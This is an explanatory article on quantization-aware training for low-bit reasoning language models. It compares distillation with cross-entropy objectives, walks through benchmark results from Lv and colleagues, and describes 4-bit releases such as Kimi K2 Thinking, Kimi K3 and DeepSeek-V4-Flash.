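Qwen3-4B has about 3.6 billion parameters in its layers and 0.4 billion in its embedding table, which many quantizers leave at 16 bits. With groups of 128 weights, the model takes about 2.7 gigabytes at 4 bits, 2.2 at 3 bits and 1.8 at 2 bits. The embedding table takes up 0.8 gigabytes in each case, so going from 3 bits to 2 saves only about a fifth of the total.

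*What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same five reasoning benchmarks as Liu and colleagues. Qwen3-4B with 3-bit GPTQ averaged 55.0%, while the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which takes about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits, averaged 48.7%. The larger model scored higher here and used less memory, but it is also newer and was trained differently.

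The advantage can disappear when the smaller model is at 4 bits instead of 16. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 74.7% with 3-bit GPTQ, and Qwen3-4B averaged 73.2% with 4-bit AWQ. The larger model needs about 12 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one 2.7. The 1.5-point gap could easily be noise on such small test sets, so the smaller model is the better choice for these tasks if memory is scarce.

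Long reasoning also requires memory for the key-value cache. In Llama-3-8B, the cache for a trace of 32,768 tokens takes up about 4.3 gigabytes at 16 bits, nearly as much as the model's 3-bit weights. A larger model whose weights barely fit in memory may therefore run out partway through a hard problem.

### Quantization-aware training

When the cheap repairs fall short, an engineer can turn to quantization-aware training, which runs the model with rounded weights ŵ and corrects the master copy w. Ordinary backpropagation gives the slope of the loss L with respect to ŵ. The approximation that treats rounding as if it changed nothing, called the straight-through estimator, uses that slope to update w:

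$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w} & \text{if } w \text{ lies within the grid's range}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A master weight of 0.4 rounds to 0 on a grid of whole numbers. If its activation is 1 and it must contribute 0.7 to offset errors in other weights, its contribution is 0.7 too low. With a loss of half the squared error, the slope with respect to the rounded weight is −0.7. The true slope with respect to the master weight is zero, since 0.41 would also round to 0, so training with the true slope would never change it. The straight-through estimator uses −0.7 as the slope for the master weight instead. With a learning rate of 0.05, the master weight rises to 0.435, 0.47 and then 0.505, which rounds to 1 and cuts the error from 0.7 to 0.3.

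The next update lowers the master weight to 0.49, which rounds to 0 again. Weights near a halfway point can keep flipping between two rounded values, a known weakness of the method. But the method adjusts weights to make up for errors anywhere in the model, whereas GPTQ does this only within one layer.

Training needs far more memory than running the model. With the widely used Adam optimizer, the weights, gradients and running averages take roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 64 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter model, before counting activations.

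The simplest training objective is cross-entropy, which rewards the model for predicting the next token of a training text. Distillation instead uses the 16-bit model as a teacher and trains the quantized model to match all its probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = \sum_t\sum_v p_{16}(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{16}(v\mid x_{<t})}{p_q(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and p₁₆ and p_q are the probabilities from the 16-bit and quantized models. Suppose the 16-bit model is equally likely to write "Wait" or to finish, and the training text continues with "Wait". Cross-entropy pushes the probability of "Wait" toward 100%, while distillation keeps it at 50%. Distillation should therefore help preserve the length of the model's reasoning as well as its answers. But it requires running the 16-bit model as a teacher, which takes another 8 gigabytes of memory for a 4-billion-parameter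 model.

### Which training works for reasoning models

Lv and colleagues trained three small reasoning models with 3-bit and 2-bit weights in groups of 128. The main training stage had 6,000 steps of 32 examples each, drawn from OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the two objectives at 3 bits, with training starting from round-to-nearest weights. Scores are averages over AIME-120, MATH-500 and GSM8K.

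| Model | 16 bits | Round-to-nearest | Cross-entropy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6% | 10.4% | 53.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.9% | 0.8% | 61.5% | 73.6% |

Distillation worked better than cross-entropy training for both models, and by 12 points for Qwen3-4B. Lv and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy does more harm to models trained with reinforcement learning, such as Qwen3-4B. Another possible explanation is the training text. The 1.5B model had originally learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so training on more of them suited it, whereas cross-entropy pushed Qwen3-4B to imitate a different model. Distillation avoids this because the student learns from its own 16-bit version.

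Starting from GPTQ's weights instead of round-to-nearest weights made training faster and more stable, but the lasting benefit was small. After distillation, the 1.5B model averaged 56.5% with the GPTQ start and 55.5% without it.

Matching the calibration text to the training text also helped. Models calibrated and trained on mathematics improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. When Lv and colleagues calibrated on mathematics but trained on Wikipedia, accuracy fell sharply and never returned to its initial level.

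The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each problem, the model generated eight solutions, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. On the distilled 1.5B model, this stage raised the model's average score from 56.5% to 58.5% and shortened its solutions. BitDistiller, an earlier training method, reached 57.1% in the same test, so the combined method's lead depends on this last stage.

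Reinforcement learning alone raised the round-to-nearest model only from 10.4% to 10.8%. Lv and colleagues explain that a badly damaged model rarely writes a correct solution to reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight attempts at a problem fail 92% of the time, leaving the model nothing to learn from. But this model still solved about 15% of the problems in MATH-500 and GSM8K, so lack of reward may not be the whole reason. The run also lasted only 250 steps, at a learning rate 40 times lower than in distillation.

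The next table shows results for the full procedure of GPTQ, then distillation, then reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the MATH-500 score followed by the average over all five benchmarks.

| Model | 16 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | Trained, 3 bits | GPTQ, 2 bits | Trained, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.0%, 41.1% | 13.3%, 12.6% | 57.8%, 31.7% | 0.6%, 0.3% | 20.2%, 15.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.4%, 48.7% | 71.6%, 38.1% | 79.8%, 43.3% | 3.7%, 5.7% | 55.0%, 28.2% |
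| Qwen3-4B | 95.3%, 70.6% | 90.1%, 55.0% | 93.5%, 62.4% | 4.8%, 6.2% | 78.3%, 41.9% |

The paper's headline result, a gain of 44.5 points over GPTQ on MATH-500 at 3 bits, comes from the smallest model, which GPTQ had damaged most. The other two models gained 8.2 and 3.4 points. On the five-test average, training recovered about half of what the two larger models had lost. Qwen3-4B still solved only 41% of the AIME problems, compared with 59% at 16 bits.

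At 3 bits, some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside mathematics, although the training text contained only mathematics. Qwen3-4B's LiveCodeBench score rose from 20.8% with GPTQ to 38.1% after training, compared with 48.4% at 16 bits. At 2 bits, however, all three trained models scored zero on LiveCodeBench and about as well as guessing on GPQA-Diamond. A developer who tested only mathematics would think that the 2-bit Qwen3-4B had largely recovered.

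The 2-bit model looks even worse when memory is taken into account. The trained 2-bit Qwen3-4B takes 1.8 gigabytes and averages 41.9%, while the ordinary 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B takes 1.2 gigabytes and averages 41.1%. The 3-bit Qwen3-4B is far better than either, but it saves only half a gigabyte over the 4-bit version, which needs little or no repair. For a model this small, retraining is worthwhile mainly when the 4-bit version won't fit in memory.

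### Models that developers train for 4 bits

Developers of several recent open-weight models do this training before release. Most quantize only the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which hold most of its parameters. According to Jokar, gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4, and Kimi K2 Thinking stores its routed experts as 4-bit integers in groups of 32. Neither model uses the 4-bit format for its attention weights, router, embeddings or output layer.

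*Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says that quantization often causes large accuracy losses in models that produce long reasoning traces, so Moonshot AI added quantization-aware training after pre-training. The company reports that the 4-bit model generates text about twice as fast, and all its published scores come from that model. *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models with New Techniques* gives the file size as 594 gigabytes, compared with a terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. Since the model has a trillion parameters, 594 gigabytes is about 4.75 bits per parameter.

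A model trained this way can reason well with 4-bit weights. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, was trained this way from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, and it uses 4-bit MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond, against 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the model scored 43.5% without tools, ten points below Claude Fable 5.

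These scores don't measure how much accuracy the models lost by using the 4-bit format, because Moonshot AI compares them with rival models rather than with 16-bit versions of themselves. Jokar cites a closer comparison from Nvidia, though it provides little evidence about long reasoning. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 from the beginning, and it scored 76.6% on MMLU, while a model trained on the same amount of text in an 8-bit format scored 77.4%.

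Other developers use similar recipes:

- DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 4-bit floating-point experts and 8-bit weights elsewhere, according to the model card cited in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).
- *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes MXFP4 training for the experts, with all activations at 16 bits. During reinforcement learning, the 4-bit model writes the solutions because this is faster. The training program simulates the same rounding, so that its probabilities match those of the model that wrote them.
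- *MobileMoE* (2026) covers small models for phones and similar devices, with 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and sizes from 0.68 to 2.75 gigabytes. Its developers used plain cross-entropy, but on the same data as in the preceding fine-tuning, so the model didn't have to imitate a new style.

Users can also continue training a 4-bit release. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, trained Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning without converting it back to 16 bits. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. In 12 hours, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 76.7% (from 13 problems to 23). The starting score is low for such a strong model, perhaps because of a limit on answer length, so the gain does not measure how much quantization damage was repaired.

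### Whether training makes rotation unnecessary

For 4-bit weights with 8-bit or 16-bit activations, training usually makes rotation unnecessary. The mixture-of-experts releases trained this way have unrotated experts, and Meta rotated only the version of its model that it quantized after training. But training is not the only reason, because Jokar notes that those releases also keep the parts with the most outliers out of the 4-bit format.

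Lv and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with four-bit activations (W4A4KV4), where the results depended heavily on the initial quantization method. Starting from round-to-nearest, which does nothing to suppress outliers, the model scored 0.6% on MATH-500 after distillation. Starting from QuaRot, its score rose from 1.2% to 11.2% with distillation, then fell to 3.6% with reinforcement learning. Starting from FlatQuant's learned maps, which aren't restricted to rotations, it rose from 64.8% to 73.2%. QuaRot probably failed more because of this model's huge key biases than because of a general weakness in Hadamard rotations.

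Training helped less at this setting than with 3-bit weights. It raised Qwen3-4B's five-test average from FlatQuant's 58.3% to 60.8%, closing about a fifth of the gap to the 16-bit score. Lv and colleagues trained on only 48,000 passages, far fewer than in pre-training, so a developer who simulates 4-bit activations for much longer might not need a transform. However, DeepSeek kept the rotation in its indexer even with such training. Someone repairing a finished W4A4 model should apply the transform before training.
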